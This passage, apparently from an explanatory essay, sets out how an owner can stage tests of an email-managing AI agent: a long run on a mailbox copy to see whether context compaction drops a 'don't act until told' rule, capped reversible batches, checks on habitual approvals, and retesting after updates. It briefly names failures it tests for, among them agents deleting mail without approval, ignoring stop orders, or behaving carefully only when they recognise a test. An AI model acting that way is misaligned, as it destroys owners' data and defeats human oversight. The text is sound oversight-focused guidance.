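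The next stage is a run long enough to include three compactions. The delete tool now works, but on a copy of the mailbox. The owner types "don't act until I tell you to" once, at the start, exactly as in the planned job. The first compaction comes after about 320 messages and later ones about every 240, so the third comes at about message 800. With a one-million-token window, three compactions take about 4,640 messages, so the run has to cover nearly the whole mailbox.

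During the run, the owner should refuse one request for approval and send one order to stop. Afterwards, the owner finds the summaries in the session's log, checks whether they contain the rule, and counts any deletions. Asking the agent about the rule would spoil the test by repeating it. If a summary omits the rule, the run counts as a failure even if the agent deleted nothing, because the next run may go differently. The owner can then move the rule to a place that compaction doesn't touch and repeat the run. One clean run is weak evidence, and it takes about nine clean runs to make a 30% failure rate unlikely.

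**Reversible actions on a capped batch.** The agent now works on the live account, but it can only archive or label messages, and the tool stops it after 50. The owner picks these at random from the whole inbox, because old mail differs from new, and practises restoring a few afterwards. If the agent has a 20% error rate, it will mishandle about ten messages here instead of 1,000, and the chance that it handles all 50 correctly is about one in 70,000. Waiting a week or two before the next step gives the owner time to notice anything missing.

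**Wider limits after review.** The cap could rise to 250 messages, then 1,250, then the remaining 3,450. If each batch is a single session, the batch of 250 stays below the compaction threshold, but the batch of 1,250 crosses it four times. The increase to 1,250 is therefore the riskiest in the plan, even though it is fivefold like those before it. The run on the copy rehearses this step. An owner can also avoid compaction by working in short sessions that each begin with the rule. The owner should change only one thing at a time, so that the cause of any failure is clear, and grant permission to delete last, if at all.

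| Step | Faults it would reveal | Faults it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only run over the whole inbox | Poor judgement about real mail, the wrong account, a bad filter | Unapproved actions, because the agent can't take any |
| Long run on a copy | A rule missing from the summary, deletions after compaction, a stop order that doesn't work | Faults specific to the live account, rare failures, an agent that is careful only because it recognises a test |
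| Capped batch of reversible actions | Errors in archiving, labelling or restoring live mail | Anything that begins only in a long session |
| Wider limits after review | Faults that grow with volume, such as running into the mail service's limit on requests | Rare errors, kinds of mail that haven't arrived yet, the effects of later updates |

### Cost and delay

Few people will do all of this to clear out old newsletters. In the first two steps, the model reads up to five million tokens of email, and it processes far more than that because the harness resends the accumulated context with every call. The whole plan could take a month, and most of that time is spent waiting.

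Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable and unimportant tasks don't warrant elaborate checks. Reversibility is a good guide to which inbox jobs qualify. Dayos scored each type of IT ticket by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled about 60% of the tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer's involvement. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent didn't work on the remaining 10%. An owner can reasonably skip the run on a copy if the agent will only ever archive mail, but that run is the most important one to keep if the agent will delete mail.

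Sellers, rather than owners, should bear most of the cost of testing an agent. A company that sells an email agent can test compaction once on copies of large inboxes, then release each new version to a small share of willing customers, who all use it on full-size jobs. If thousands of owners each ran the same test themselves, they would spend much more in total and learn less.

### Approvals given by habit

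Each step depends on someone reviewing the results, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. A staged rollout could make this worse, because each batch without errors gives the owner another reason to skim the next.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate or very quick decisions may mean that reviewers are approving automatically, though a very good agent would also produce a low rejection rate. A more direct check is for someone else to add a few obviously wrong proposals to the real ones, such as deleting a tax return, and see whether the reviewer catches them.

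Having the agent ask for fewer, larger decisions should also help. An owner can carefully review one plan that includes the filter, the number of messages it matches and 20 random examples, but not 5,000 separate requests.

Approvals from the trial can also cause trouble later. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, but permission to run a command can last for the whole project. An approval given when the project was small may therefore still apply when the project contains valuable data. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, but it may not ask when a familiar command is applied to a hundred times as many files. The joint guidance warns about a related weakness, in which a system checks permissions only at startup and an attacker exploits the outdated result. It is safest to cancel all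 trial approvals before connecting the real account.

### Updates that make earlier results stale

A trial tests one combination of model, harness and settings, and that combination may not last long. According to IMDA, OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and had released more than 100 updates by 27 April 2026, which is more than one every two days. An owner who spends a month on the four steps could finish with software quite different from what they tested in the first. A harness can also switch models in the middle of a job, as happened to Guillemot.

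IMDA's framework treats model updates and tool changes as reasons for a new review. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. That rule is sensible in general, but it would wrongly treat a change to the prompt that requests the summary as minor. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, switching to OpenClaw's summarising prompt greatly raised the share of rules that GPT-5.4-mini kept in agent sessions. A change in the other direction could invalidate everything the owner had established about compaction.

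Staying on the tested version isn't a good solution either, because an owner who refuses updates also misses security fixes. By late April, IMDA had counted more than 400 known security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them high severity. A reasonable compromise is to install updates between large jobs and hold them back during a job, unless an update fixes a serious vulnerability.

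The copied mailbox makes retesting easier. If the owner keeps it, along with the original instructions and a record of what the agent did, they can repeat the long run overnight after each major update. Until the agent passes, it can go back to reading and suggesting.
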